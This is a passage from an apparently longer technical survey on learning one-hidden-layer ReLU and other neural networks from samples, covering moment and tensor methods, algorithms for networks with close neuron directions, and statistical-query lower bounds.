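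Zhong and colleagues prove the upward curvature for ReLU, squared ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, among others. Their proof excludes linear and squared neurons, whose directions also couldn't be identified in the one-output networks discussed earlier. The convergence proof for gradient descent requires a smooth activation, while the guarantee for the starting point requires one where multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by a power of that number. Squared ReLU meets both requirements, but ReLU isn't smooth, so the complete guarantee doesn't cover it. The theorem also assumes noiseless outputs, no biases and linearly independent directions.

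In experiments with five squared-ReLU neurons, the number of samples needed for reliable recovery grew roughly in proportion to the input dimension, as the theory predicts. In ten dimensions, gradient descent converged fastest when it started from the tensor estimates. It also converged from a random first layer if the output weights were already correct, but not when both layers started at random.

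### Building the moments into the loss

A learner can also avoid the explicit decomposition and choose a loss function whose minima are the hidden directions. Ge, Lee and Ma (2017), in *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks with Landscape Design*, start from a formula for the ordinary squared error. Suppose a student network with unit directions u_j and output weights b_j tries to reproduce f. Up to a constant, its average squared error is the sum over all degrees m of

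(c_m²/m!) × ‖(a₁v₁^{⊗m} + … + a_k v_k^{⊗m}) − (b₁u₁^{⊗m} + … + b_k u_k^{⊗m})‖²,

where the norm treats the array as one long vector. Ordinary training is therefore an attempt to decompose tensors of every degree at once, and it can fail. With 50 perpendicular ReLU neurons in 50 dimensions, no noise and fresh samples at every step, stochastic gradient descent stalled at a positive error. When the student's activation contained only the degree-2 and degree-4 Hermite parts of ReLU, training did recover the directions. Ge and colleagues could not prove that this always works.

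They do prove it for a different loss that uses only the fourth moment and has three parts:

- A penalty on every pair of student vectors that both overlap the same hidden direction, equal to the sum of a_i(v_i·u_j)²(v_i·u_l)² over all i and all j ≠ l.
- A small reward for every student vector that lies close to one hidden direction, proportional to the sum of a_i(v_i·u_j)⁴.
- A penalty that keeps the length of each student vector near 1.

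The learner can estimate the loss and its gradient from samples without knowing the hidden directions that appear in these expressions. Contracting the fourth moment four times with u_j gives c₄ times the sum over i of a_i(v_i·u_j)⁴, and contracting it twice with u_j and twice with u_l gives the penalty for that pair.

With the reward alone, all student vectors could converge to the same hidden direction. The pair penalty alone, with unit vectors, has false minima once the largest output weight is more than twice the smallest. When the reward is small enough and the length penalty large enough, every local minimum gives the hidden directions up to order, sign and a small change of length. Stochastic gradient descent then finds these directions in polynomial time, and regression recovers the output weights.

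The proof requires positive output weights, since a negative weight would turn the penalty on overlaps into a reward. It also requires c₄ ≠ 0 and at most as many neurons as dimensions. The main theorem covers perpendicular directions, and the paper extends it to linearly independent ones.

### Exact answers and biases

Estimated averages always contain some error, but Bakshi, Jayaram and Woodruff (2018), in *Learning Two Layer Rectified Neural Networks in Polynomial Time*, recover the weights of noiseless ReLU networks exactly, up to order and positive rescaling. Their algorithm first approximates the weights and then solves a system of linear equations, which is enough because a ReLU network is linear in its input once the active neurons are known. With mean-zero noise, the algorithm recovers the weights to any accuracy ε from a number of samples polynomial in 1/ε. These results assume Gaussian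 inputs, and for arbitrary inputs the problem can be NP-hard with only two neurons.

In these networks, the first-layer weights and the output weights must each form a matrix of rank k, so there must be at least k outputs. Bakshi and colleagues have a slower algorithm for fewer outputs. Its running time is exponential in k, and it doesn't allow two neurons whose output weights are non-negative multiples of each other. With a single output, it therefore allows at most two neurons, one with a positive output weight and one with a negative output weight.

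Biases cause a different difficulty, which Awasthi, Tang and Vijayaraghavan (2021), in *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations*, resolve for ReLU networks with one output. A bias shifts the kink away from zero, so c_m is no longer the same for all neurons. For m ≥ 2, a neuron with unit direction v and bias b contributes

(−1)^m a He_{m−2}(b) φ(b) v^{⊗m}

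to the moment of degree m, where φ(b) = exp(−b²/2)/√(2π). Setting b = 0 gives the constants in the table. But He₂(t) = t² − 1 is zero at t = 1 and t = −1, so a neuron with either of these biases disappears from the fourth moment, and an algorithm that decomposes only that moment will miss it.

Decomposing the third moment as well solves this. Two consecutive Hermite polynomials are never zero at the same point, so every neuron appears in at least one of the two arrays. Dividing a neuron's third-moment coefficient by its second-moment coefficient gives −b, where b is its bias, and the second-moment coefficient then gives the output weight. These steps determine v and b only up to a common sign. If the directions are linearly independent, the degree-1 moment determines the signs, because only one choice fits it.

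A neuron with a large positive or negative bias is still hard to detect. At b = 5, the neuron is active on all but about three in ten million inputs, so on any realistic sample it looks like a linear function. At b = −5, it is almost never active. Awasthi and colleagues recover the neurons with moderate biases and approximate the rest by a single linear function, which adds at most two neurons to the learned network. The network still predicts accurately, but the method does not recover the directions of the neurons with large biases.

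### Inputs that are not Gaussian

If the inputs are Gaussian but correlated, the learner can estimate their covariance and transform them to standard Gaussian inputs, at some cost in accuracy. For other smooth densities, one can repeat the integration by parts with the actual density p in place of the Gaussian one. The Hermite array then becomes the score function

S_m(x) = (−1)^m × (m-th derivatives of p at x) / p(x),

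and the average of f(x)S_m(x) again equals the average of the m-th derivatives of f. The directions still appear as tensor powers, although their coefficients may now differ from neuron to neuron, because projections along different directions can have different distributions. Janzamin and colleagues built their method on score functions of degree 3. They point out that the density is known when the learner designs the inputs, as in a poll or a drug trial. Discrete inputs have no density to differentiate, and the corresponding problem for inputs of zeros and ones includes learning parities with noise, which computer scientists believe to be hard.

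When the density is unknown, estimating its derivatives can require an enormous number of samples. *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks under General Input Distributions* (Gao, Makkuva and colleagues, 2018) estimates them by fitting a polynomial to the log-density around each point, and uses the result to extend the designed loss to general smooth densities. With fourth-degree polynomials, the error bound for the degree-4 score shrinks like n^(−1/(10+d)) for n samples in d dimensions. In ten dimensions, halving this bound takes about a million (2²⁰) times as many samples. Higher-degree polynomials improve the rate if the density is smooth enough. In simulations, which were only in two dimensions, the error fell faster than the bound.

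ReLU networks don't require density estimation when the input distribution is symmetric, meaning that x and −x are equally likely. ReLU(v·x) is half the sum of v·x and |v·x|. When one averages output times input, the absolute-value part drops out because |v·x|x cancels between x and −x. The average is then half the covariance matrix of the inputs times the sum of the a_i v_i. Rong Ge and another group of co-authors used this symmetry in a 2018 algorithm, and Bakshi and colleagues combined that algorithm with their own method to get exact recovery from noiseless data. Both results need at least k outputs, and Gao and colleagues note that the 2018 technique does not carry over to other activations.

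### Linear independence and the condition number

All the methods that divide by M or whiten it need linearly independent directions. If the k directions span fewer than k dimensions, M has no inverse on a k-dimensional space. Nearly dependent directions are also a problem, because inverting M then magnifies sampling errors. The usual measure of near-dependence is the condition number of V, its largest singular value divided by its smallest. For two unit vectors at an angle θ, it equals cot(θ/2), which is 1 at a right angle, about 11 at 10 degrees and about 115 at 1 degree.

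The sample bounds can grow steeply with the condition number of the weight matrix. The bound of Janzamin and colleagues contains the largest singular value squared and the smallest to the power −6. For two unit weight vectors, narrowing the angle between them from 90 to 10 degrees multiplies this factor by more than 500,000. The bounds of Zhong and colleagues also contain the product of all the singular values, each divided by the smallest. With ten neurons, if nine singular values are twice the smallest, the condition number is only 2 but this product is 512. These are upper bounds, and the algorithms may need far fewer samples. But Bakshi and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed to recover the weights must grow at least in proportion to the condition number.

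If a network has more neurons than dimensions, its directions can't be linearly independent, but their tensor powers may be. For example, three directions 120 degrees apart in the plane add up to zero, but the matrices v₁^{⊗2}, v₂^{⊗2} and v₃^{⊗2} are linearly independent. Awasthi and colleagues use this by treating pairs of indices as single indices in moments of degree 5 and 6. In ten dimensions, their method can handle up to 54 neurons if a small random perturbation has moved the weights away from degenerate positions. Higher tensor powers allow more neurons, but the polynomial bounds on time and samples are larger. The degree-1 moment may no longer determine the signs, because different signs can give the same function, as when all three of the 120-degree neurons are reversed.

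Work since 2015 has removed several earlier restrictions. Methods for ReLU networks no longer require zero biases, positive output weights or at most as many neurons as input dimensions. In 2026, work by Zheng and by Diakonikolas and colleagues also removed the condition that directions be independent or well separated, but only for networks with positive output weights. Liu's method doesn't need Gaussian samples, but it requires query access to the network. When output weights have both signs, the terms of the low-degree moments can cancel, and Awasthi and colleagues consider an efficient algorithm unlikely without further assumptions.

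## Can such a network be learned when its directions lie close together?

Tensor decomposition has to distinguish every hidden direction from the others, which takes many more samples when two of them nearly coincide. Take two ReLU neurons with output weight 1 whose directions v₁ and v₂ form an angle θ. If we leave out the constant c₂, their second moment M has eigenvalues 1 + cos θ and 1 − cos θ. The smaller one is about θ²/2, or 0.00005 at an angle of 0.01 radians (0.6 degrees). Because the decomposition divides by M, sampling errors have to be smaller than this, which takes hundreds of millions of samples. The decomposition then has to distinguish the neurons by the eigenvalues (v₁·u)² and (v₂·u)², which differ by at most sin θ, or 0.01. If the two directions coincide, M has only one nonzero eigenvalue, and more samples don't help.

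A learner that only has to predict can avoid this difficulty by replacing the two neurons with one. When the directions are 0.01 radians apart, the average squared error is only about 5 × 10⁻⁸. This suggests that a learner could predict well in polynomial time however close the directions are. Two preprints from October 2026 claim to prove this for positive networks without biases.

### A cover of the directions

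Such a learner needs only a cover, a short list of unit vectors with at least one near each hidden direction whose output weight matters.

Zheng sharpens the earlier bound on the effect of turning a ReLU neuron from u to v, from ‖u − v‖ to ‖u − v‖/√2. This shows how fine the cover has to be when the output weights are positive and add up to at most 1. If we drop every neuron with output weight below a₀ and move each of the others to the nearest vector in the cover, at a distance of at most r, the dropped neurons contribute at most ka₀/√2 to the error and the moved ones at most r/√2. The total error is at most (r + ka₀)/√2. With k = 100 neurons, using a cover of radius 0.007 (0.4 degrees) and dropping neurons with output weights below 0.00007 therefore gives a root-mean-square error of at most 0.01. This bound doesn't depend on the angles between the neurons.

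The cover also doesn't need the right signs. The learner can estimate the linear part of f by averaging the output times the input, then subtract it. This leaves only a sum of absolute values |v_i·x|.

Finding a cover is much harder than using one. A list that covers every direction in d dimensions to within r needs roughly (1/r)^(d−1) vectors. For a positive network, the learner can first use the second moment to find the span of the important directions, which has at most k dimensions. But for k = 20 and r = 0.1, covering every direction in that span would still take about 10¹⁹ vectors.

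### Running times under Gaussian inputs

The first algorithms for positive networks searched the span more or less directly. In 2020, Ilias Diakonikolas, Daniel Kane and co-authors did this by trying candidate networks within it, according to Diakonikolas and colleagues. A network of k vectors in k dimensions has k² coordinates, which explains the exponent k² in their running time. The same year, Diakonikolas and Kane used higher moments to find polynomials that are nearly zero at all the hidden directions. They proved that a fairly small list covers all the points where such polynomials are nearly zero, which reduced the exponent to log² k.

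The next advance was a way to work with moments of very high degree. *Implicit High-Order Moment Tensor Estimation and Learning Latent Variable Models* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2024) applied it to positive networks and several other problems. In 2023, Chen and co-authors gave the first algorithm for output weights of either sign that runs in polynomial time for every fixed k. Chen and Narayanan then improved its running time, and Diakonikolas and Kane improved it further with a method based on Schur polynomials. In this table, ε is the target error and "poly" means a polynomial in the quantities that follow.

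| Algorithm | Output weights | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Diakonikolas, Kane and co-authors, 2020 | Positive | poly(d/ε) + (k/ε)^O(k²) |
| Diakonikolas and Kane, 2020 | Positive | poly(dk/ε) + (k/ε)^O(log² k) |
| Diakonikolas and Kane, implicit moments | Positive | poly(d, k) · 2^poly(1/ε) |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, October 2026 | Positive | poly(d, k, 1/ε) |
| Zheng, October 2026 | Positive | poly(d, k, 1/ε) |
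| Chen and co-authors, 2023 | Either sign | Polynomial in d and 1/ε for fixed k |
| Chen and Narayanan | Either sign | (dk/ε)^O(k²) |
| Diakonikolas and Kane, Schur polynomials | Either sign | (dk/ε)^O(k) |

All these algorithms learn to predict, and none assumes a minimum angle between directions. For ten neurons in 100 dimensions, with ε = 0.1 and every unspecified constant set to 1, the exponential term is 10²⁰⁰ for the 2020 search over networks and tens of billions for the method with exponent log² k. For output weights of either sign, the last two rows give 10⁴⁰⁰ and 10⁴⁰.

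### Moments that are too large to write down

A moment of degree 20 in 100 dimensions has 10⁴⁰ entries, so no computer can store it. Diakonikolas and Kane instead compute a compact description of the moment. The learner can use this description to approximate the inner product of the moment with any other array that has a compact description. They developed the technique from an earlier algorithm by Li and Liu for separating clusters of Gaussian data.

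A compact description is possible because the moment of a k-neuron network is built from only k tensor powers, and these span at most k dimensions at every degree. Zheng uses a version of the technique that builds up the span one degree at a time:

1. Start with at most k perpendicular arrays of degree j − 1 whose span nearly contains the tensor powers v_i^{⊗(j−1)}.
2. Take the outer product of each array with each of the d coordinate axes. Since v^{⊗j} is the outer product of v^{⊗(j−1)} and v, the span of the resulting kd arrays nearly contains the powers v_i^{⊗j}.
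3. From samples, estimate the moment of degree 2j restricted to this span, which is a matrix with kd rows and kd columns.
4. Keep the k leading eigenvectors, and go on to the next degree.

With ten neurons in 100 dimensions, the matrix has 1,000 rows and columns at every degree. The learner stores each array as a procedure for computing it from the arrays of the previous degree. Because the output weights are positive, the terms of the matrix cannot cancel. An eigenvector with a small eigenvalue therefore carries little of the total output weight, and the learner can safely discard it.

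Diakonikolas and Kane use these moments to approximate f by a polynomial, its Hermite expansion up to some degree n. The kink in ReLU makes this expansion converge slowly, because the average square of the part above degree n shrinks only like n^(−3/2). By their criterion, an error of 0.01 for a single neuron with output weight 1 requires n of about 140, and the running time contains a factor 2^O(n). The running time is therefore polynomial in d and k but exponential in a power of 1/ε. For neurons with cosine responses of a fixed frequency, the expansion converges much faster, and the same method takes time polynomial in d, k and 1/ε.

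This learner returns a compressed polynomial, which does not list the hidden directions. Diakonikolas and colleagues also point out that the known bounds on the time to evaluate this polynomial at a single new input are superpolynomial.

### Amplifying one cluster of neurons

The algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues uses high moments to find directions and never tries to approximate f by a polynomial, so the slow convergence doesn't matter. It contracts a moment with a random vector u, called a probe. If p is even, contracting the moment of degree p + 2 with p copies of u gives, apart from a constant, the matrix

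a₁(v₁·u)^p v₁^{⊗2} + … + a_k(v_k·u)^p v_k^{⊗2}.

The exponent p amplifies small differences in the probe's correlations with the hidden directions. If the probe has correlation 0.3 with one direction and 0.2 with another, the first correlation is only 1.5 times the second. When both are raised to the 20th power, the first is about 3,300 times the second. The matrix is then almost a multiple of v^{⊗2}, where v is the first direction, so its leading eigenvector is close to v.

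Neurons that lie close together cause no trouble because they are amplified together. For example, suppose three neurons in the plane have output weight 1 and lie at 0, 4 and 60 degrees, with a probe at 10 degrees. With p = 2, the third neuron still pulls the leading eigenvector to about 8 degrees. With p = 20, the third neuron's coefficient is below 0.0002, and the leading eigenvector is at 2.2 degrees, between the two close neurons. This one vector is within 3 degrees of both, whereas a decomposition would have to separate them.

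The amplification only has to be large enough to offset the number of competing neurons and the smallest output weight that matters. If the probe favours one cluster by a factor of 1 + ξ, (1 + ξ)^p must exceed a fixed power of k/ε, so p needs to grow only like log(k/ε). Factors such as 2^O(p) then remain polynomial in k/ε.

The learner doesn't know the hidden directions, so it tries many random probes. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that, for each cluster with enough output weight, a random probe favours that cluster with probability at least one over a polynomial.

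Estimating the matrix accurately is harder. With 100 neurons in general position, a random unit vector in their span typically has a correlation of about 0.1 with each direction, and 0.1²⁰ is 10⁻²⁰. Detecting a signal this weak would take an enormous number of samples. For the exponents the method needs, the number of samples grows faster than any polynomial in k/ε, though slower than an exponential. A longer probe strengthens the signal but also magnifies the errors in the estimated moments.

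Complex probes reduce this magnification. Diakonikolas and colleagues give the example of an error that contributes the sum of the squared entries of u, multiplied by the identity matrix. If u has 100 independent standard normal entries, the squares are all positive, and their sum has an average square of 10,200. If each entry also has an independent standard normal imaginary part, the squares are complex numbers that point in random directions and largely cancel, so the average squared size of the sum is only 800. The signal does not cancel, because the algorithm contracts with equal numbers of copies of u and its complex conjugate, so each neuron's coefficient contains the positive number |v_i·u|^p. Together with an implicit computation of the moments, complex probes reduce the algorithm's complexity to a polynomial.

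The result is a list of polynomial length. With high probability, for every hidden direction with enough output weight, the list contains a vector within about 8 degrees of it, up to sign. The list also contains vectors that aren't near any hidden direction.

### Refining, testing and pruning

An angle of 8 degrees is too coarse for accurate prediction. To improve a candidate q, the algorithm collects samples whose inputs have a small projection onto q. It keeps each sample with probability

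exp(−(γ⁻² − 1)(q·x)²/2),

where γ is a small positive number. On average, this retains a fraction γ of the samples. The inputs that remain are still Gaussian, but their standard deviation along q is γ instead of 1. Dividing the projection onto q by γ makes them standard Gaussian again, and in the new coordinates the outputs still come from a positive ReLU network without biases. The component of each weight vector along q has shrunk by a factor of γ, while the part perpendicular to q is unchanged.

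This magnifies the angles between directions close to q. Suppose two hidden directions are each 5 degrees from q, offset from it in perpendicular directions, so that they are 7 degrees apart. With γ = 0.01, they are 89 degrees apart in the new coordinates. The coarse search that couldn't separate them in the original coordinates can now do so easily. However, 99 percent of the samples are lost, and both output weights shrink to about 9 percent of their original size.

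In the new coordinates, the search estimates the perpendicular part of each nearby neuron, which is the direction in which q should turn. For a hidden direction within an angle r of q, one of these estimates is accurate to about 26 degrees, up to sign. The algorithm turns q by 4r/5 both ways along every estimate and adds the results to its list. At least one vector in the list is then within 3r/5 of the hidden direction. Three such steps reduce the radius to 0.216r but also produce many useless vectors.

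To remove these, the algorithm tests each candidate with one more average. Multiplying the output by a Hermite polynomial of q·x of high even degree p, averaging, and dividing by a known constant gives

a₁cos^p(θ₁) + … + a_k cos^p(θ_k),

where θ_i is the angle between q and v_i. Suppose there is a single neuron with output weight 1, and p = 1,000. For a candidate at 0.1 radians, this average is about 0.007. For one at 0.2 radians, it is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. A threshold between the two values separates near candidates from far ones. With more neurons, the test depends on positive output weights, because a negative term could otherwise cancel the contribution of a nearby neuron.

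Many of the surviving candidates lie near the same hidden direction. The algorithm goes through them in order and keeps a candidate only if it is farther than 2.02 times the current radius from all those already kept. Every surviving candidate has a hidden direction near it, and two kept candidates are too far apart to share one, so at most k remain. Without this pruning, the list's length would multiply in every round and soon become too large.

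Pruning can remove the best vector for a neuron, but only if it keeps another one nearby, so the radius grows by a factor of at most 3.02. One complete round therefore multiplies the radius by at most 0.216 × 3.02, or about 0.65. Seventeen rounds are enough to shrink it to 0.001 radians.

The algorithm then finds the only remaining unknowns, the coefficients, by fitting the outputs with the estimated linear function plus a linear combination of |q₁·x|, …, |q_m·x| with non-negative coefficients, where m is at most k. This is again a convex problem.

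### What the output says about individual neurons

The result has the form

h(x) = g·x + α₁|q₁·x| + … + α_m|q_m·x|, with m at most k.

Diakonikolas and colleagues guarantee that, with probability at least 2/3, the root-mean-square difference between h and f is at most ε times the root mean square of f, whatever the angles between the hidden directions. They say the method extends to outputs with independent mean-zero noise, using resources that grow at most polynomially with the size of the noise.

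The vectors q_j form a cover, so they give some information about the hidden directions. The test ensures that every q_j also lies near some hidden direction. But we cannot tell from the theorem how many neurons a vector represents, and α_j may not match their total output weight, because shifting weight between two neighbouring vectors may hardly change the predictions.

The signs are also missing, and the linear term does not always determine them. For example, the three bias-free neurons 120 degrees apart compute the same function as their reversed copies. So does a network of six neurons, each with output weight 1/2, with one along each v_i and one along each −v_i.

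Zheng uses this freedom to return a smaller positive ReLU network. The algorithm first fits neurons along both q_j and −q_j for every vector in the cover. It then shifts output weight between the two neurons in each pair, keeping each pair's total and the overall linear term fixed, until many neurons have weight zero. The function stays exactly the same, and at most k + min(k, d) neurons remain. Because the algorithm chooses the signs in this network partly to reduce the number of neurons, they may not match the signs of the true neurons.

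### Noisy outputs and targets outside the class

Zheng's preprint has the same main result for positive networks, but its algorithm finds the coarse directions differently. It contracts a high moment with a sequence of random vectors, choosing each one based on the results of the earlier contractions. The final matrix usually belongs to one cluster of neurons. The algorithm repeats this many times and keeps the directions that come up often enough. A neuron with more output weight comes up more often, and directions far from every neuron are rare.

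Zheng makes stronger claims about noise. The outputs may contain mean-zero noise that is stronger at some inputs than at others, as long as its overall variance is at most σ². The number of samples needed then grows in proportion to 1 + σ² times a polynomial in the other quantities.

A further theorem covers misspecified outputs, whose average at each input need not come from a positive network at all. Let V be the variance of the noise, and let A be the average squared distance between the true average output and the best positive network with k neurons and total output weight at most 1. The algorithm returns a positive network of about k log(2/ε) neurons, up to a constant factor, whose average squared error is at most

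V + C k³ log^(9/2)(2k/ε) A + ε

for some fixed number C. The noise enters this bound only once, as V, which no predictor could avoid. The misfit A, however, has a very large factor in front of it. For ten neurons and ε = 0.01, the factor is about nine million even if C = 1. The average square of a positive network in this class is at most 1/2, so the bound means something only if A is below about 5 × 10⁻⁸. It therefore covers outputs that are extremely close to those of a positive network, and it gives no useful guarantee for data that such a network fits only roughly.

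Zheng also states a result about recovering the directions themselves. Given a chosen threshold τ for the output weights and a radius r, the algorithm returns at most k vectors. Every neuron with output weight at least τ is within r of one of these vectors, up to sign, and every returned vector is within r/3 of some neuron. Two neurons closer together than r may still share a vector. If r is less than half their distance, the list must contain a separate vector for each, provided that both have output weight at least τ. The algorithm's complexity is polynomial in d, k, 1/τ and 1/r, so it grows only polynomially as the distance between the neurons to be separated shrinks.

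Diakonikolas and colleagues say that Zheng's paper, which appeared shortly before theirs, lacks most of the proof details, but a version of it contains written-out proofs. Both papers are preprints, and neither lists an accepting journal or conference.

Neither result is a practical algorithm yet. Diakonikolas and colleagues' bound on the number of samples needed to test a single candidate contains the factor (k/ε₀)^810, where ε₀ is the smallest output weight that counts. The constants in Zheng's main proof require moments of degree above 10¹³. These numbers come from convenient choices in the proofs, and the methods may need far less in practice, but neither paper reports an experiment. Zheng lists reducing the exponents as a goal for future work.

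### Output weights of both signs

Close directions can also matter for prediction when the output weights have both signs. For example, the outputs of two neurons with weights 100 and −100 and directions 0.01 radians apart nearly cancel, leaving a sum with a root mean square of about 0.7. If a learner represents both neurons by the same vector, the weights cancel exactly and it predicts zero everywhere. To do better, it needs a cover finer than 0.01 radians. In general, the required radius depends on the size of the individual output weights relative to the function, and cancellation can make that size difficult for the learner to determine.

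Neurons whose output weights have opposite signs can also cancel in the moments. Four neurons in the plane at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, with output weights 1, −1, 1 and −1, have a second moment of zero, because the first and third contribute the identity matrix and the other two subtract it. The 2020 algorithms for positive networks start by using this moment to find the span of the directions, so here their first step would find nothing. The fourth moment of these four neurons is not zero, but larger groups can cancel at higher degrees too.

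Biases can have the same effect even when every output weight is positive. For example, two neurons along the same direction with biases 0 and 2 partly cancel in the fourth moment, because the factor b² − 1 in their coefficients has opposite signs. Both October 2026 papers assume there are no biases.

The algorithms in the last three rows of the table allow mixed signs, but their running times are at least exponential in the number of neurons, so they are polynomial only when that number is fixed. The new method for positive networks does not extend directly to mixed signs. It uses the data only through averages of the output times a function of the input, and lower bounds for algorithms of that kind rule out such an extension. Diakonikolas and colleagues describe it as an open problem whether any other method can learn bias-free networks with mixed signs in time polynomial in d, k and 1/ε.

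## Which of these networks are hard to learn from samples?

Even when output weights have both signs, a polynomial number of samples contains enough information to predict the outputs, so any difficulty is computational. Theorists have proved that certain algorithms fail on certain networks, using the cancellation of neurons in low-degree moments and problems from cryptography. These theorems are about prediction, but they also apply to direction recovery, because a learner that has the directions and biases can easily fit the output weights and then predict the outputs.

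### Eight neurons whose low moments cancel

Consider this function of two variables:

f(x) = |x₁| + |x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|/√2 − |x₁ − x₂|/√2.

Since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), f is a sum of eight ReLU neurons without biases. They are the four neurons from the earlier example of a vanishing second moment, together with a reversed copy of each. Their directions are 45 degrees apart, and their output weights alternate between 1 and −1. At distance r from the origin, f is about −0.41r on the axes and 0.41r on the diagonals. Its root mean square is about 0.34, so it is far from zero, but its low moments all vanish:

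- Degree 0: The output weights add up to zero, so the average of f is zero.
- Degree 1: Opposite neurons have equal output weights, so their directions cancel.
- Degree 2: The four original neurons already cancel, and so do their reversed copies, because reversing a neuron doesn't change its second moment.
- Degree 3: Opposite neurons cancel again, and c₃ is zero for ReLU anyway.

The fourth moment is the first that carries any information. If we contract it four times with e₁, the positive neurons contribute 2 and the negative ones subtract 4 × (1/√2)⁴ = 1, so the result is c₄, or about −0.399. Contracting it instead with a unit vector at angle α to the first axis gives about −0.399 cos 4α.

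More neurons can raise this degree. Suppose 2k neurons are spaced at equal angles of π/k around the circle, again with alternating signs. Rotating the plane by π/k moves each neuron onto a neighbour of opposite sign, so f becomes −f. As a function of the angle φ, f can therefore contain only frequencies that are odd multiples of k, as in cos(kφ) and cos(3kφ). A polynomial of degree below k contains only frequencies below k, so its product with f averages to zero, and every moment below degree k vanishes.

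For ReLU, k has to be even. When k is odd and at least 3, opposite neurons have opposite signs, so each pair adds up to a linear function. These linear functions add up to zero, so the network is zero everywhere.

### Hiding the plane in many dimensions

To make a hard problem, we choose a random plane in d dimensions, spanned by perpendicular unit vectors p and q, and let the output be f(p·x, q·x). A learner has to find the plane before it can predict better than the constant zero. Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2020) used this construction to prove a lower bound in *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*, which also contains the first of the algorithms for positive networks.

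The bound applies to correlational statistical-query algorithms. Such an algorithm chooses a tolerance τ and a function q(x) with values between −1 and 1, and receives the average of f(x)q(x) to within τ. It has no direct access to samples, but simulating one answer takes roughly 1/τ² of them.

Suppose no unit vector in one plane has a projection longer than ρ onto the other. Because the moments below degree k vanish, the two hidden functions, each scaled to have average square 1, have correlation at most ρ^k. Random planes in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so ρ is small. For any fixed c between 0 and 1/2, one can choose about 2^(d^c) planes, up to a constant in the exponent, so that ρ is at most of order d^(c−1/2) for every pair.

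Now suppose the answer to every query is zero. This answer is valid for every plane whose function has a correlation of at most τ with q, so it rules out only planes with a higher correlation. If it rules out N planes, and their functions have pairwise correlations of at most η, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives N²τ² ≤ N + N²η, or N ≤ 1/(τ² − η). For example, with 40 neurons (k = 20) and planes with ρ = 0.1, η is 10⁻²⁰, and a query with tolerance 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ rules out at most 10²⁰ planes. Simulating one such query takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ samples, and when d is large, 10²⁰ is a tiny fraction of all the planes.

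By the theorem, an algorithm that learns every mixed-sign network of k neurons to within a small constant error must make at least 2^(d^Ω(1)) queries or use a tolerance as small as d^(−Ω(k)), where Ω(k) means at least a fixed multiple of k. A tolerance that small requires at least d^Ω(k) samples. The best exponent for mixed signs in the earlier table of running times is also proportional to k.

In the same month, *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (Goel, Gollakota and colleagues, 2020) introduced a different family of networks. Each network f uses j of the d coordinates and has one neuron for each of the 2^j sign patterns on them, with direction (±1, …, ±1)/√j. Each neuron's output weight is the product of its signs. With j = 2 and ReLU neurons, for example, f(x) = |x₁ + x₂|/√2 − |x₁ − x₂|/√2. Reversing the sign of a chosen coordinate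 turns f into −f, while reversing any other coordinate leaves f unchanged. If two networks use different sets of j coordinates, reversing a coordinate that only one of them uses changes the sign of their product, so the average of the product is exactly zero.

This argument only requires the input distribution to stay the same when coordinates change sign, but it gives a weaker bound. With m neurons, the learner needs d^Ω(log m) queries even at a tolerance of d^(−Ω(log m)), whereas the exponent in the other construction is proportional to the number of neurons.

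### Which algorithms these bounds cover

Gradient descent on the squared error is correlational. For a student h, the gradient of (h(x) − y)² is 2h(x)∇h(x) − 2y∇h(x). The learner can average the first term using the known input distribution, without any outputs. The second term is the output times a function of the input. The bounds therefore cover gradient descent on students of any architecture and size, as long as the gradients are accurate only to within the tolerance. They also cover the moment methods of the earlier sections, including the October 2026 algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues for positive networks.

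Goel and colleagues also trained networks on functions from their family. In one experiment, they trained a student with 1,280 neurons on 6,000 samples from a target with 256 ReLU neurons in 14 dimensions. The training error fell close to zero while the test error stayed high. This agrees with the theorem but is weak evidence for it, because the student had more than three times as many parameters as samples and could have overfitted for other reasons.

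Statistical-query bounds don't cover ordinary stochastic gradient descent, because it updates on individual samples. Goel and colleagues explain why an unconditional bound for it is unlikely soon. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon had shown that stochastic gradient descent on a suitably built network can imitate any polynomial-time learner, so such a bound would prove that P ≠ NP. But these networks are highly artificial. In *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) prove bounds for more natural student models whose gradients are not dominated by rare extreme values. They show that plain stochastic gradient descent on two-layer networks can't learn certain periodic functions of one projection from polynomially many samples. They also warn that statistical-query bounds are sometimes too pessimistic, because real gradient noise is not chosen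 by an adversary.

### Squaring the outputs

The word "correlational" matters a great deal here, because a learner can find the hidden plane easily by squaring the outputs. Let P be the matrix that projects onto the plane. For the eight-neuron function, and for all the larger alternating ones,

average of f(x)²H₂(x) = (average of f²) × P.

Because f² is never negative, the positive and negative neurons no longer cancel. After scaling, the matrix has eigenvalue 1 on the plane and 0 in directions orthogonal to it. Polynomially many samples in d are enough to estimate the matrix, however large k is. Independent mean-zero noise in the outputs does not change the estimate on average. Once the learner has found the plane, it only has to fit a function of two variables.

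For every network without biases, the squared outputs also reveal at least one direction in the span of the neurons. Such a network satisfies f(cx) = cf(x) for c > 0. With Gaussian inputs, this implies that the eigenvalues of the matrix above add up to twice the average of f², so they can't all be zero. The alternating networks are therefore hard for a particular way of using the data, but easy for a method that uses the squared outputs.

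A general statistical-query algorithm may ask for the average of any bounded function of x and y, including one that squares y. Proving lower bounds for these algorithms is difficult when outputs are real numbers without noise. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, credit Santosh Vempala and John Wilmes with identifying the obstacle. If any two functions in a finite list agree with probability zero, a single pair (x, y) almost surely identifies the function. Suppose the functions are numbered in binary. A query can then ask for the average of the first digit of the function's number, which is exactly 0 or 1, and a few more queries give the remaining digits. Computing these queries may take exponential time, but the statistical-query model counts only the number of queries and their tolerances. This method works on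 the alternating networks on planes that meet only at the origin.

The obstacle disappears if each output is a random label, 1 or −1, whose average is a squashed version of f(x), such as tanh(f(x)). Then y² is always 1, so any query is the sum of a part that depends only on x and a correlational part. Goel and colleagues use this to prove their bound for all statistical-query algorithms in classification.

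### One hidden layer with biases and noise

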